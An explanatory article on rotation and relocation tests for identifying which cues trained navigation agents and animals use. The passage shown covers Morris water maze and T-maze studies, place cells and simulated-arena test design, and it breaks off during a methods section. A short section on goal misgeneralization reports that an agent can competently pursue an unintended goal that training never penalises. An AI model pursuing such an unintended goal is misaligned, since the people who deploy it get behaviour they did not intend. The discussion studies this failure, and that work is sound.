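# Testing which environmental cues a trained navigation agent relies on by rotating and relocating its surroundings

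## Why does success in training not show which cues an agent uses?

A simulated navigation agent is a program that learns by trial and error to reach a goal in an artificial room or house. Even if it reaches the goal every time, it may be using its distance from the walls, a picture on one of them, an object that happens to stand near the goal or a built-in compass. As long as all of these stay in place, the results look alike whichever cue the agent uses. Rotation and relocation tests distinguish between them by turning or moving some features of the surroundings, leaving the rest alone and recording where the agent goes. Psychologists developed the method with rats in mazes and pools, decades before it was applied to neural networks.

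### How an agent learns to reach a goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each time step, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The function that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and today it is usually a neural network. Training changes the network's weights so that the agent's actions bring in more reward over time. When training ends and the weights stay fixed, the policy is frozen.

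Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a standard laboratory task in which a rodent swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. The simulated pool is a flat square, 300 units on a side, with an invisible platform 20 units wide towards the south-east corner. The agent looks out along 12 lines spread over one radian (about 57 degrees), and each line returns the colour and distance of the wall or poster it hits, giving 24 numbers per step. The agent can turn left or right by 0.2 radians, move forward 10 units or do nothing. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the platform and 0 otherwise. Each attempt, called an episode, starts from a random position and heading and ends when the agent reaches the platform or after 200 steps.

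An agent like this never sees the whole arena at once, so a single observation can fit several positions. Researchers call such a task partially observable and usually handle it by giving the agent memory. Liu and Borisyuk gave their network a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, so the policy acts on both the current observation and a trace of earlier ones. The agent can therefore still use a poster after turning away from it. Memory also allows path integration, which is keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements, even with no landmark in sight.

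### Landmarks, frames and locations

A landmark is any feature of the surroundings that an agent can use to determine a position or direction. Behavioural researchers classify landmarks by location. *Disentangling the Role of the MEC and LEC*, a survey of brain-lesion studies in rats, defines proximal cues as objects inside the space where the animal moves, which it can approach and explore, and distal cues as flat visual cues outside that space. Rats with damage to the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, failed to learn the location of a platform in a pool from distal cues in the room, but learned it from three objects placed in the pool.

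Apparatus cues are easier to overlook. They are part of the movable arena, like the wall of a pool. The wall looks the same all the way round, so it gives no direction, but a swimmer can still use it to judge how far the platform is from the edge. *Control of rodent and human spatial navigation by room and apparatus cues* (Hamilton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) contrasts the wall with the room cues, which are the posters and furniture beyond the pool.

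Describing a position requires a reference frame, which consists of a reference point and a direction. An egocentric frame takes both from the agent's own body ("ahead and to my left"), while an allocentric frame takes them from the surroundings ("in the south-east corner"). *Missing the egocentric spatial reference* illustrates the difference with a walk to a bridge, which a person can complete either by repeating a memorised series of left and right turns or by following landmarks. In Liu and Borisyuk's arena, everything the agent observes is egocentric, since each distance is measured from its own head, but the platform's position is fixed in an allocentric frame.

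When an arena can move, "the place of the goal" has two meanings. In *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task* (2008), Hamilton, Akers and colleagues trained rats in a pool 1.5 metres across, then pushed it 75 centimetres to one side on rollers. The platform's absolute location is its original spot in the room, and its relative location is the same position within the pool, now 75 centimetres away. Until the pool moves, these are the same point, so a rat that swims straight to it could be heading for either. The rat could also be using what the researchers call directional responding, which means setting off in a learned direction, such as east, whatever exact place that leads to.

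### One arena, two policies

This example uses the same square arena, with a single poster in the middle of the north wall and the goal in the south-east. The goal's centre is 50 units from both the south and east walls, a distance chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Unlike Liu and Borisyuk's agents, this agent has a compass.

One policy finds the poster and works out the goal's position from it. The goal is 250 units out into the arena from the poster and 100 units to the right of someone facing the poster. Another policy doesn't use the poster. It follows the compass south until the wall is 50 units away, then east until the next wall is 50 units away. This policy needs the compass, because without it or the poster, the four corners of a square look the same. Liu and Borisyuk's agents had this problem in a version with four walls of one colour and no poster. In about a quarter of episodes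 the first corner they tried was the right one, in another quarter it was the second, and in the remaining half they had to keep circling.

Suppose both policies are frozen and each runs for a thousand episodes in the arena where it trained. Both reach the goal every time. The poster-follower may take a few more steps because it has to turn and look for the poster, but an agent can be slow for many reasons, so the delay doesn't reveal which cue it uses. The agents behave differently if the poster is moved to the middle of the east wall. For an agent facing it there, the point behind and to the right is in the south-west, so the poster-follower goes to the south-west corner. The compass-follower still goes to the south-east, and the two end up 200 units apart, ten times the width of the platform.

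An agent could also combine cues, using the poster instead of a compass to tell which wall is which, and then measuring its distance from the walls. Hanging the poster on the east wall does not distinguish this agent from one that follows only the poster, but sliding the poster a short way along its own wall does.

| Where the poster hangs | Goes by the poster alone | Goes by walls and compass | Goes by walls, with the poster as compass |
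|---|---|---|---|
| North wall, middle (as in training) | Goal | Goal | Goal |
| East wall, middle | South-west corner | Goal | South-west corner |
| North wall, 60 units further west | 60 units west of the goal | Goal | Goal |

Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues (2023), in *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience*, distinguish five basic ways of getting to a goal: aiming at something visible there, keeping a course relative to a directional signal such as a compass bearing, following a path, covering a known distance in a known direction, and locating the goal by its position relative to landmarks. They point out that an agent often has several of these available at once and may switch between them or blend them.

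### Why a better training score does not help

A policy that relies on the wrong cue fails in training only if some episodes make that cue misleading, so more training will not necessarily correct it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this point with the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so that "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" usually require the same moves. The paper calls a training layout non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. Such layouts "never offer a training signal against" pursuing the wrong goal, because an agent that pursues it loses no reward. In the poster arena, "go to the spot fixed by the poster" is such a wrong goal, and every episode is non-distinguishing.

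A few exceptions in training may not be enough to rule out a policy that follows the wrong goal. Suppose the return (the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counting for less) is scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training layouts in which the two goals differ, and ε the shortfall from the best possible average return that training leaves uncorrected. A policy that always follows the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each exceptional layout and nothing in the others, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training could end on this policy. For example, if the poster had hung on the wrong wall in one training episode out of a hundred, an agent within one per cent of the perfect score could still be following only the poster. The theorem shows only that such a policy can survive training. It does not cover how often training produces one, which depends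 on what the network learns most easily.

Designers who notice this problem usually vary the cues independently of each other. This helps, but the agent's own habits can make the cues correlate again. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a T-shaped maze where a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals gives the reward. The signal appears once, and afterwards the agent observes only its location. The maze is designed so that location is unrelated to the signal, but once the agent has settled on one route for green and another for purple, its location on a route reveals which signal it saw. The agent can then forget the signal and navigate by location alone. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one route to the other. Returns dropped, as one would expect if the agents had stopped using the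 signal. The agents could have reached the same positions in the original maze, so the only unfamiliar thing was being on a route they didn't normally take for that signal.

Success in training is more informative when some trials leave out a cue. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes an agent on a simulated linear track that must stop in a reward zone. It can stop when it observes the cue that marks the zone, or it can track its position by path integration and stop where the zone should be. The cue was missing on half of the trials, and the agent learned to find the zone with and without it. Its success without the cue shows that it has some other method. But either method would work when the cue is present, so success on those trials doesn't show which one the agent used.

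### What depends on the answer

The cue a policy uses determines what it does when the surroundings change. This makes no practical difference in a fixed arena, but it matters for a home robot when someone rearranges the furniture.

*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tests agents in simulated houses before and after a change of appearance, using the same weights and starting poses. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) succeeded in 94% of episodes in the training house. After cumulative changes to lighting, sky, objects and surfaces, they succeeded in 29%, though the navigation problem was the same. A different type of agent, which plans ahead and uses a ready-made vision network, still succeeded in 83%. The size of the drop also depended on the house, and in one house the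 PPO agents still succeeded in 79% of episodes. *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) likewise reports that methods with similar success in training differ in success once the scene changes.

Built-in sensors are cues too, and a strong one can account for most of an agent's success. Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022, *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*) studied agents that must travel to a point specified only by its distance along two axes. With a perfect position sensor and compass, an agent reached 99.8% success even though its cameras and movements were noisy. Partsey and colleagues say the lack of that sensor is the main, and perhaps the only, cause of the drop in performance under realistic conditions. Someone who saw only the success rate might think the agent was good at interpreting the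 rooms it saw.

A fall in the success rate shows that something the agent relied on has changed, but not what changed or where the agent went instead. An agent that wanders aimlessly gets the same score as one that goes straight to the wrong corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, following Paul Christiano, distinguish failures in which the agent is no longer capable from failures in which it competently pursues something unintended. The poster-follower fails in the second way, which only a record of where it goes will reveal.

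### The two tests

In a rotation test, the experimenter turns one group of cues around the arena by a known angle and leaves the others fixed, as when the poster moves from the north wall to the east wall. If the agent's search location turns by the same angle, its behaviour follows the cues that turned. If the location stays the same, its behaviour follows the fixed cues, and an intermediate result suggests a blend. In a relocation test, the experimenter shifts the arena, a landmark or the goal by a known distance without turning it, as with the pool on rollers or the poster slid along its wall. Both tests create a cue conflict, in which two cues that agreed throughout training point to different places. The experimenter often also removes the goal, which makes the test a probe trial. A rat that finds no platform keeps swimming, and the experimenter measures where it keeps looking.

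## How did animal experiments separate one cue from another?

Both tests grew out of a dispute among psychologists over what a rat learns when it learns the way to food. Clark Hull and others held that it learns a series of movements, such as turning right at a junction, while Edward Tolman held that it learns where the food is. Whyte, in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, calls these response learning and place learning, and defines place learning as learning a location relative to the cues around it. A rat that had learned either one would take the same path through an unchanged maze, so researchers had to change the maze to find out which it had learned.

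### Place, response and direction in the T-maze

A T-maze has a stem that ends at a crosspiece, where the rat chooses the left or the right arm. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) used two starting arms, so a rat did not always reach the junction from the same side. If the crosspiece runs from west to east, the east arm is on the right of a rat coming from the south and on the left of a rat coming from the north. Some rats always found food in the same arm, wherever they started, and others always found it after the same turn. Hamilton, Akers and colleagues report in *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding* that the rats that had to reach one place learned quickly, while those that had to make one turn learned much more slowly. This result became central to Tolman's theory that animals form a cognitive map, an internal representation of a layout that allows them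 to take new routes through it.

But the maze itself did not move, so the east arm was in the same spot in the room on every trial and always lay to the east. Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews (1949) pointed out that the rats might have learned to go east. To test this, they rotated and shifted the whole maze between trials and placed the food so that, for each group of rats, only one rule always led to it.

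| What the rat could learn | Same on every trial | Different from trial to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The turn at the junction | The direction and the place of the food |
| Direction | The direction in which the food arm points | The turn and the place |
| Place | The food's spot in the room | The turn and the direction |

Rats that could rely on a turn or a direction made the fewest errors, and rats that could rely only on the place made the most. Blodgett and colleagues concluded that place contributes almost nothing in a T-maze compared with turn and direction, and that Tolman's rats had probably been heading in a learned direction.

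The design measures how easily a rat learns a rule when no other rule works, not which rule it follows when all of them work, as they do in a maze that never moves. The place group may also have had trouble because a rat that doesn't notice that its starting point has changed will run as if it were still at the old one. Skinner and colleagues (2003) confirmed the general pattern in a T-maze and an open field, but they also found that rats learned a place just as well as a direction when the starting points were easy to tell apart. They made the points easier to distinguish by spacing them further apart and carrying the rats to them along paths of different lengths. Horne and colleagues (2007) found that place learning also depended on noticing the starting point in a plus-shaped maze.

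A rat may also be able to keep a direction without any landmark. In *Cues for Spontaneous Alternation*, Douglas (1966) studied rats' habit of entering, on a second unrewarded run through a T-maze, the arm they skipped on the first. He tested many possible cues, alone and in combination, and found only two effects. Rats had a weak tendency to avoid their own odour trail and a much stronger tendency to go the opposite way at the choice point. Douglas suggested that rats sense relative direction or position with receptors in the inner ear. If so, rotating everything visible in the room would leave this internal direction cue unchanged.

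### Moving the pool

In the water pool that Liu and Borisyuk simulated, a rat could reach the platform by learning its place in relation to the posters and furniture in the room, or by directional responding. *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation* notes that the two may look identical until the experimenter does something like moving the apparatus. Researchers generally took success as evidence of place learning because the task seemed to rule out response learning. The rat enters the water at several points around the edge, so no fixed series of turns leads to the platform.

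Hamilton and colleagues moved their pool 75 centimetres, a distance equal to its radius. The platform stood halfway between the centre and the wall. If it was on the east side and the pool moved east, its old spot in the room ended up 37.5 centimetres west of the new centre. This spot was still in the water and just as far from the wall, but on the opposite side from the platform's spot within the pool. In the probe trial, the rat started from the north or south edge, equally far from both spots, and a camera filmed it from above for 30 seconds. The researchers recorded how soon the rat entered a circle 66 centimetres across around each spot, how long it stayed there, how often it crossed the exact area of the platform, and its average distance from each spot. A control group took the same test with the pool unmoved.

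In the first experiments of this kind, published in 2007, rats searched at the relative location after either 8 or 36 training trials and treated the absolute location like any untrained spot. The 2008 paper reported six further experiments to test how general this was, each changing something that might have been expected to favour the absolute location.

| Experiment | What came before the test | Most common first choice in the moved pool |
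|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 to 240 trials, pool and platform fixed | Relative location, 8 of 8 rats |
| 2 | Sitting on the platform, no swimming in that room | Relative location, 12 of 16 |
| 3 | Platform moved to a new spot every four trials | Relative location, 6 of 8 |
| 4 | Pool alternating between two positions, platform fixed in the room | A relative location, 6 of 8 |
| 5 | Pool moving among four positions, platform fixed in the room | Absolute location, 6 of 8 |
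| 6 | Pool and platform fixed, pool wall nearly under water | Absolute location, 6 of 8 |

Experiment 1 tested whether rats would come to prefer the absolute location with enough training. Sixteen rats had 12 trials a day for 20 days, about six times the usual amount, and were tested after 60, 120, 180 and 240 trials. By the end of training they reached the platform in about 2.4 seconds. In all four tests, all 8 rats in the moved pool went first to the relative location, and all 8 controls went first to the absolute location. The moved rats showed no more interest in the platform's old spot than the controls showed in the arbitrary spot on the opposite side of their pool. The moved rats' search was a little less concentrated than the controls', which Hamilton and colleagues attributed to the change of surroundings.

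In Experiment 2 the rats learned the task in a different room. In the test room they only sat on the platform for two minutes, once or four times, with the walls and posters in view. If looking around from the goal teaches an animal where it is, the rats should have favoured the absolute place. They didn't, though the evidence that they favoured the relative location was weak too. Across all 16 rats in the moved pool, the two locations didn't differ significantly on any of the four measures. A difference appeared only after the researchers set aside five rats that showed no preference and mostly circled near the wall. The experiment is most useful for clarifying what "directional responding" means, because these rats had never swum in the test room and so couldn't have learned to swim in a particular direction there.

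In Experiment 4, Hamilton and colleagues moved the pool back and forth between two positions while keeping the platform at one spot in the room, so the rats had to find the same place in two different parts of the pool. The rats learned to do this, and 7 of 8 went straight to the right spot with the pool in either familiar position. But when the pool was in a new position, 6 of 8 swam to one of the two parts of the pool where the platform had been during training. They had apparently learned a separate directional habit for each pool position, which during training could be mistaken for knowledge of the platform's place in the room.

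After training with four pool positions, the rats in Experiment 5 did go to the absolute place, even when the pool stood in a new position. They took longer to learn than a second group, for which the platform moved with the pool, and all 8 rats in the second group passed their own test. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that rats can learn a place in the water but learn a direction more readily. The test leaves another explanation possible, because each new pool position lay midway between two familiar ones. When the pool stood to the north-east, the correct spot was in its south-west part. A rat that blended the habits it had learned for the northern position (go south) and the eastern position (go west) would also have swum south-west and ended up about 11 centimetres short of the target, well inside the circle. The rats in Experiment 4 chose one habit instead of blending two, which makes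 this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

### What the wall of the pool does

In Experiment 6, Hamilton and colleagues raised the water so that 4 centimetres of the pool wall showed above it instead of 22, and used clear plastic sheets to keep the rats in. The pool and platform stayed fixed during training, as in Experiment 1. This time 6 of 8 rats in the moved pool went first to the absolute location, after 12 trials and again after 24. They reached it sooner and spent more time there, but they did not cross it significantly more often or stay significantly closer to it, so their preference was weaker than the controls'.

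Nothing about the posters had changed, so the wall must influence how rats use them. Hamilton and colleagues had proposed in 2007 that rats use the room cues to choose a direction and the wall to judge how far to swim. If so, lowering the wall should not have changed the direction. It did, so the 2008 paper leans towards another explanation, in which the rat learns a position within the pool and uses the room to tell one side of the pool from the other. This also fits Experiment 2, in which the rats never swam towards the platform, and the second group in Experiment 5, whose correct heading varied with the starting point. This explanation corresponds to the policy in the poster arena that measures its distance from the walls and uses the poster as a compass.

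But raising the water also exposed more of the room and may have made the starting points easier to tell apart, which Skinner and Horne found to matter on dry land. Hamilton and colleagues reply that most of the cues hung high enough to be visible over the wall anyway, and that rats learned faster with the wall showing than without it. They accept that a much larger pool might favour place navigation. In their view, the results don't refute cognitive map theory but are hard to reconcile with a single map of room and pool together, since the rats behaved as though the relative location were more like the trained place than the trained place itself.

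The same laboratory then showed that even the preference for place in the nearly full pool doesn't last. In Hamilton and colleagues' follow-up, separate groups of 8 rats had 12, 24 or 36 trials before a single test in the moved pool. After 12 trials, 7 of the 8 preferred the absolute location, though weakly. After 24, four preferred the absolute location and four the relative location. After 36, all 8 preferred the relative location. On average, the 24-trial group showed no preference, although each rat had a clear one. Experiment 6 had found 6 of 8 rats still choosing the absolute location after 24 trials. The two results differ by only two rats, but the groups are small, so the timing of the shift isn't settled.

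The shift bears on an older claim by Packard and McGaugh (1996) that rats in a dry T-maze at first went to the correct place and later switched to a fixed turn. Because the maze never moved, Skinner and colleagues suspected that the early behaviour was directional. The nearly full pool is better evidence of a true early preference for place, since the rats could have used the relative location and did not. The shift also means that a test given at one point in training describes the animal only at that point.

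### Turning the landmarks

Moving the pool sideways changes positions but hardly changes directions. A chalkboard to the west is still to the west, so it takes a rotation test to find out whether the rats get their sense of direction from the chalkboard, the shape of the room, a noise from the corridor or the inner ear.

In *Hippocampal contribution to vector model hypothesis during cue-dependent navigation*, Commins describes a water-maze test of this kind. Twenty-eight rats learned to find a platform in the north-east quadrant. The cues stood behind the platform for half of the rats and on the far side of the pool for the other half. In a test without the platform, the cues stayed in place for half of each group and were rotated 180 degrees for the rest. Among the rats with cues behind the platform, those whose cues had not moved spent 38% of the test in the north-east quadrant and 15%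 in the south-west, while those with rotated cues spent 10% in the north-east and 40% in the south-west. The rats with distant cues also followed them.

In a second experiment on how the rats used these cues, rats with the cues on the far side took longer to find the platform, averaging 25 seconds against 19, and made more than twice as many turns away from the cues. They swam towards a cue to get a bearing and then turned back towards the platform, turning closer to it as training went on. Commins takes this as evidence that the cues first act as a beacon and later supply direction and distance.

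The rotation is better evidence that the rats took direction from the cues than that they took distance from them. The cues turned around the centre of the pool, so the new target was as far from the wall as the old one. A rat that took its direction from the cues would go to the new target whether it took its distance from the cues or from the wall. Telling these two cases apart would require sliding the cues inwards or outwards. The cues also turned as a set, so the test can't show whether the rats relied mainly on one of them.

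Neuroscientists used the same manipulation while recording from single brain cells. A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. John O'Keefe and Dulcie Conway (1978) recorded place cells in rats on a T-maze inside a ring of curtains, with a light, a white card, a fan and a buzzer as controlled landmarks. When they rotated the landmarks together relative to the laboratory, the place fields rotated too. Many cells kept their fields when only some of the landmarks remained, so those cells did not depend on any single landmark.

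Robert Muller and John Kubie (1987) reduced the landmarks to one. Their rats searched for scattered food pellets in a grey cylinder with a white card covering a little over a quarter of the wall. After they turned the card by 90 degrees, the place fields turned by the same amount. When they removed the card, each field kept its size, shape and distance from the wall, but its angle around the cylinder became unpredictable. The card had set the orientation of the cells' map, and the wall was enough to preserve the rest. Hamilton and colleagues later proposed a similar division between cues for the pool. However, Muller and Kubie's rats had no fixed goal, so their paths could not show which cue they would have steered by.

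Turning the cues can also put them in conflict with the rat's own sense of direction, so experimenters often disorient the animal first, for example by rotating it in a covered container. Disorientation can affect learning, and the effect may depend on the task. *Finding a goal on dry land and in the water* starts from two earlier studies in which disorientation made it harder for rats to learn where a goal was on a dry maze with radiating arms but made no difference in the water. The dry maze was also much harder, so the different results could be due to difficulty just as easily as to the water.

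### When the shape of the box is the cue

Ken Cheng (1986) used disorientation to separate the shape of an enclosure from the markings on it. His rats found food at one spot in a rectangular box, about twice as long as it was wide, with a distinctive panel in each corner. He then took each rat out, disoriented it and put it into an identical box with the food buried at the same spot. The rats often dug in the right place, but they dug nearly as often at the diagonally opposite spot, where the food would be if the box had been turned 180 degrees.

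A rat facing a corner of a rectangle sees the long wall on either its left or its right. The long wall is on the same side at diagonally opposite corners and on different sides at adjacent ones. A rat that remembered only the shape could therefore rule out two corners but not choose between the other two, which is the pattern Cheng found. The panels would have distinguished those two corners, but the rats made little use of them. Cheng argued that a separate part of the rat's spatial system, which he called a geometric module, records the shape of the surroundings but not colour, texture or smell. His rats did learn to make some use of the panels when the food stayed in the same corner for many trials.

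The design depends on disorienting the rats, because a rat that kept its sense of direction could have told the two matching corners apart without looking at the panels, and its success would not have shown whether it used shape or markings. The design doesn't show how the rat stores the shape. A rat with a map of the box would make the diagonal error, but so might one that remembered only the view from the goal, because the edges of the walls look much the same from both corners. Not everyone accepts that animals process shape in a separate module. Commins describes a model by Miller and Shettleworth (2007) in which the shape of an enclosure competes with other cues under the same rules of association, so the animal comes to rely on some cues more than others.

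### Changing a landmark's size or spacing

An animal that searches at the correct distance from a landmark may know that distance, or it may be looking for the spot from which the landmark looks the right size. Changing the landmark's size can separate these possibilities, but moving it can't, because the animal would follow it in either case. Brian Cartwright and Thomas Collett (1983) trained honeybees to find sugar water in a plain room, at a fixed distance and direction from a black cylinder. They then removed the food and replaced the cylinder with a larger or smaller one. The bees searched further from a larger cylinder and closer to a smaller one, near the distance at which it filled as much of their view as in training.

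The bees searched on the correct side of the cylinder even though it looks the same from every side, so they must have had another source of direction. Cartwright and Collett proposed that a bee stores something like a snapshot of the landmarks as seen from the goal, holds it in a constant orientation, and moves to reduce the mismatch between the snapshot and what it sees. This would let the bee find the goal without working out where it is.

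Collett, Cartwright and Smith (1986) ran a similar test on gerbils looking for buried sunflower seeds, with a different result. When they moved two landmarks further apart than in training, the gerbils searched at two spots, each at the trained distance and direction from one of the landmarks. A snapshot would not produce that behaviour. In the explanation Commins calls the vector model, the animal remembers the direction and distance from the goal to a landmark, observes the direction and distance from itself to the same landmark, and subtracts the first from the second. For example, if a landmark stands 200 centimetres north of the gerbil, and the gerbil remembers that the landmark is 50 centimetres north and 80 centimetres east of the goal, then the goal is 150 centimetres north and 80 centimetres west of the gerbil. The subtraction works only if "north" is the same direction in both cases,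 so an animal that navigates this way still needs something to fix its directions, which experimenters can look for with a rotation test.

Navigating by a landmark close to the goal may also depend on different parts of the brain than navigating by the room cues around a standard pool. Pearce, Roberts and Good (1998) trained rats to find a platform at a fixed distance and direction from one conspicuous landmark near it. Rats with hippocampal damage could do this but could not solve the standard pool task. Hamilton and colleagues take this as a sign that following a vector from a nearby landmark and directional responding in the pool are different processes, even though both lead the animal to a spot that moves with a cue.

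### Turning the animal's starting point

All these experiments assume that the animal uses some external cue, but mice in a circular maze did very well without using the large pictures on its wall. The arena was 120 centimetres across and had 100 holes in the floor, with food in one of them. The pictures were four black symbols on white backgrounds, each symbol about 15 centimetres across, spaced around the wall. The home cage could slot into any of four entrances, so a mouse could start from a different side without anyone picking it up. The researchers washed and turned the floor between trials to remove scent trails, and scattered crumbled food beneath it to mask the smell of the reward.

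Eight mice entered the arena from a different side on each trial, while the food stayed in the same hole, nearest one of the symbols. They had to use the symbols to find the food efficiently, and they never learned to. They travelled about 12 times the direct distance to the food on the first trial and about 15 times on the last. Another eight mice always entered from the same side. Their paths shortened from 18 times the direct distance to 1.4 times, and the time they took to reach the food fell from over four minutes to about seven seconds.

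The researchers then rotated the starting point by moving the home cages of trained mice to another entrance, a quarter or half of the way around the arena. They left the pictures in place and took the food away. Mice steering by the pictures would have gone to the hole where the food used to be. Instead, after every rotation, the mice searched at the hole in the same position relative to their new entrance, as expected if they were repeating the movements that had worked before, such as 70 centimetres forward and 30 to the left. Other mice learned the task just as quickly without the pictures, and a group of four learned it in total darkness, with fans drawing the air out of the home cage to remove scent gradients.

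This is strong evidence that the mice didn't need the pictures, but weaker evidence that mice in general can't use such pictures. The symbols may not have been noticeable enough. The mice had also spent several days before training finding food in the same arena with no pictures on the wall, which may have taught them that pictures were irrelevant. Rats in the pool readily learn from varying starting points. Rotating the entrance also left the mice with a cue besides self-motion, because the doorway moved with them. A mouse leaving it in the dark could still feel where the opening was, and the researchers describe the starting point as the one fixed local cue the mice needed. From there, path integration would guide the mouse to the food.

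They also used the rotation to test whether mice can combine two separately learned routes. Eight mice learned to find food at one site, A, and then at another, B, always from the same entrance. In a test with both sites empty, five of them went to B and then to A, although they had never received food for making that trip. Three of those five had sometimes gone from A to B during training. With another eight mice, the researchers moved the starting point by half a turn before the test, with no pictures on the wall. These mice went to where B and then A would be relative to the new entrance, so the shortcut had turned with the entrance.

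## How is a rotation or relocation test built and scored for an artificial agent?

Rotation and relocation tests are easier to run in a simulated arena than with animals. The experimenter can move a poster by changing a number and can use a fresh copy of the same trained network in every condition, whereas a rat starts its second test having already learned something from the first. But simulation also makes it easy to run a test that gives the same result whichever cues the agent relies on. If the experimenter turns the entire virtual room without changing anything the agent observes, a plot of the agent's path will look as if the agent had followed the room.

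### Listing the cues and predicting where they lead

The experimenter first lists everything in the agent's input that could indicate a position or a direction, then groups the cues that will move together. In the poster arena described earlier, the groups are the walls, the poster and the compass. Another arena might add objects near the goal, a floor pattern or a light that casts shadows. The start of an episode can also be a cue, because an agent that always starts facing north can work out its heading for as long as it can keep track of its turns.

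Elapsed time also belongs on the list. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* describes agents that learned to stop in a reward zone on a linear track. They might have done this by counting steps instead of tracking distance. The researchers therefore tested them at speeds not used in training, at which counting steps would have put them in the wrong place. The agents still stopped accurately, so they must have been using their speed to track their position.

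For each group of cues, the experimenter then writes down where an agent relying on those cues would go, as in the earlier table for the poster arena. This needs to happen before the test, because an explanation made up afterwards can fit almost any path.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, documented how often researchers skip this step. They surveyed papers that explain the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents with saliency maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. Only three of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers came with further experimental evidence. Some claims, such as that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy, could not be refuted by any experiment. Atrey and colleagues recommend that every claim state which features are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what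 behaviour results. In a navigation test, that behaviour is going to a particular place on the map.

They also recommend changing the state of the simulated world instead of editing the image. Blurring the poster out of the agent's view produces a picture that the simulator would never draw, and the network may respond to it arbitrarily. If the experimenter moves the poster itself, the simulator draws a new, consistent view. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated arena built for this kind of work and modelled on animal experiments. The experimenter sets each object's position, rotation, size and colour in a configuration file and can change them between episodes.

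### Why turning everything together tests nothing

Many simulated agents receive only egocentric views. Suppose the agent stands at point p and faces in direction θ, and a landmark stands at point c. Let R(θ) be the operation that turns an arrow by the angle θ. From the agent's point of view, the landmark is at

v = R(−θ)(c − p).

Now turn the whole scene by an angle φ and shift it by s, with the agent included. The landmark moves to R(φ)c + s, the agent moves to R(φ)p + s, and its new heading is θ + φ. From the agent's point of view, the landmark is now at

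R(−θ − φ)(R(φ)c + s − R(φ)p − s) = R(−θ)(c − p) = v.

The shift cancels in the subtraction, and the two turns undo each other. The same holds for every landmark and every point on the walls, so the agent's first observation is unchanged. If its memory also starts in the same state, the policy chooses among its actions with the same probabilities, the agent moves to the corresponding point of the turned scene, and the argument applies again at the next step. The new path is the old path, turned and shifted. On a fixed map, the agent appears to have followed the cues perfectly, but any policy would produce this result, including a network with random weights.

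Rotating everything except the agent reveals little about which cues it relies on, because the agent sees only what it would have seen from another starting position and heading in the original arena. If it trained from all positions and headings, the test is an ordinary episode.

The same problem can arise when the experimenter moves only one cue, if the cues left in place look the same after a turn. For example, the four plain walls of a square arena look the same after a quarter turn, so moving a poster from the middle of the north wall to the middle of the east wall produces the original scene, turned by 90 degrees. Only an agent with a compass can detect the change. In the square arena of *Visuospatial navigation from the bottom-up* (2024), the four walls are all different, and the agent observes only which wall lies at which angle. Shifting every wall one place round would again turn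 the whole scene, but swapping two walls would give an arrangement that no turn could produce.

| Change to the poster arena | Agent with egocentric views only | Agent that also has a compass |
|---|---|---|
| Everything turns 90°, agent included | No test | Compass against everything visible |
| Poster moves to the middle of the next wall | No test, only a different start | Compass against poster |
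| Poster slides 60 units along its wall | Poster against walls | Poster against walls |

The cues therefore have to move relative to one another, unless the agent has an input tied to the outer world. A compass is one such input, since its reading changes from θ to θ + φ after the turn. Coordinates are another, and so is a fixed overhead view, where anything that moves in the arena also moves in the image. The link to the outer world is sometimes less obvious. In *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020), the agent lives on a grid 15 squares wide, observes only the eight squares around it and has four actions, each of which changes its position. It has no heading, so its input always has the same orientation, which amounts to having a compass.

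Moving the starting point can also separate cues. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* rotated the mice's entrance so that it pointed to one hole while the pictures on the wall pointed to another.

To test path integration, the landmarks have to move partway through the episode, because an agent that hasn't started moving has no record of its own movements for them to contradict. Kessler, Frankenstein and Rothkopf (2024), in *Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions*, analysed experiments in which people walked to three places in turn and then had to return to the first. Before the return, the surroundings disappeared for 8 to 20 seconds, and on some trials the landmarks came back rotated by 15 degrees. An experimenter could do the same to a simulated agent by blacking out its view, which Beyret and colleagues' arena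 allows, and rotating the landmarks before the view returns.

### Running the episodes

The experimenter freezes the network's weights and switches off any random exploration used in training. *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, reports on five agents that learned to reach one corner of a grid, each trained with different random numbers. The researchers ran each frozen network for 1,000 episodes from starting squares drawn evenly from the whole grid, using a separate random seed (the number that fixes a sequence of random choices).

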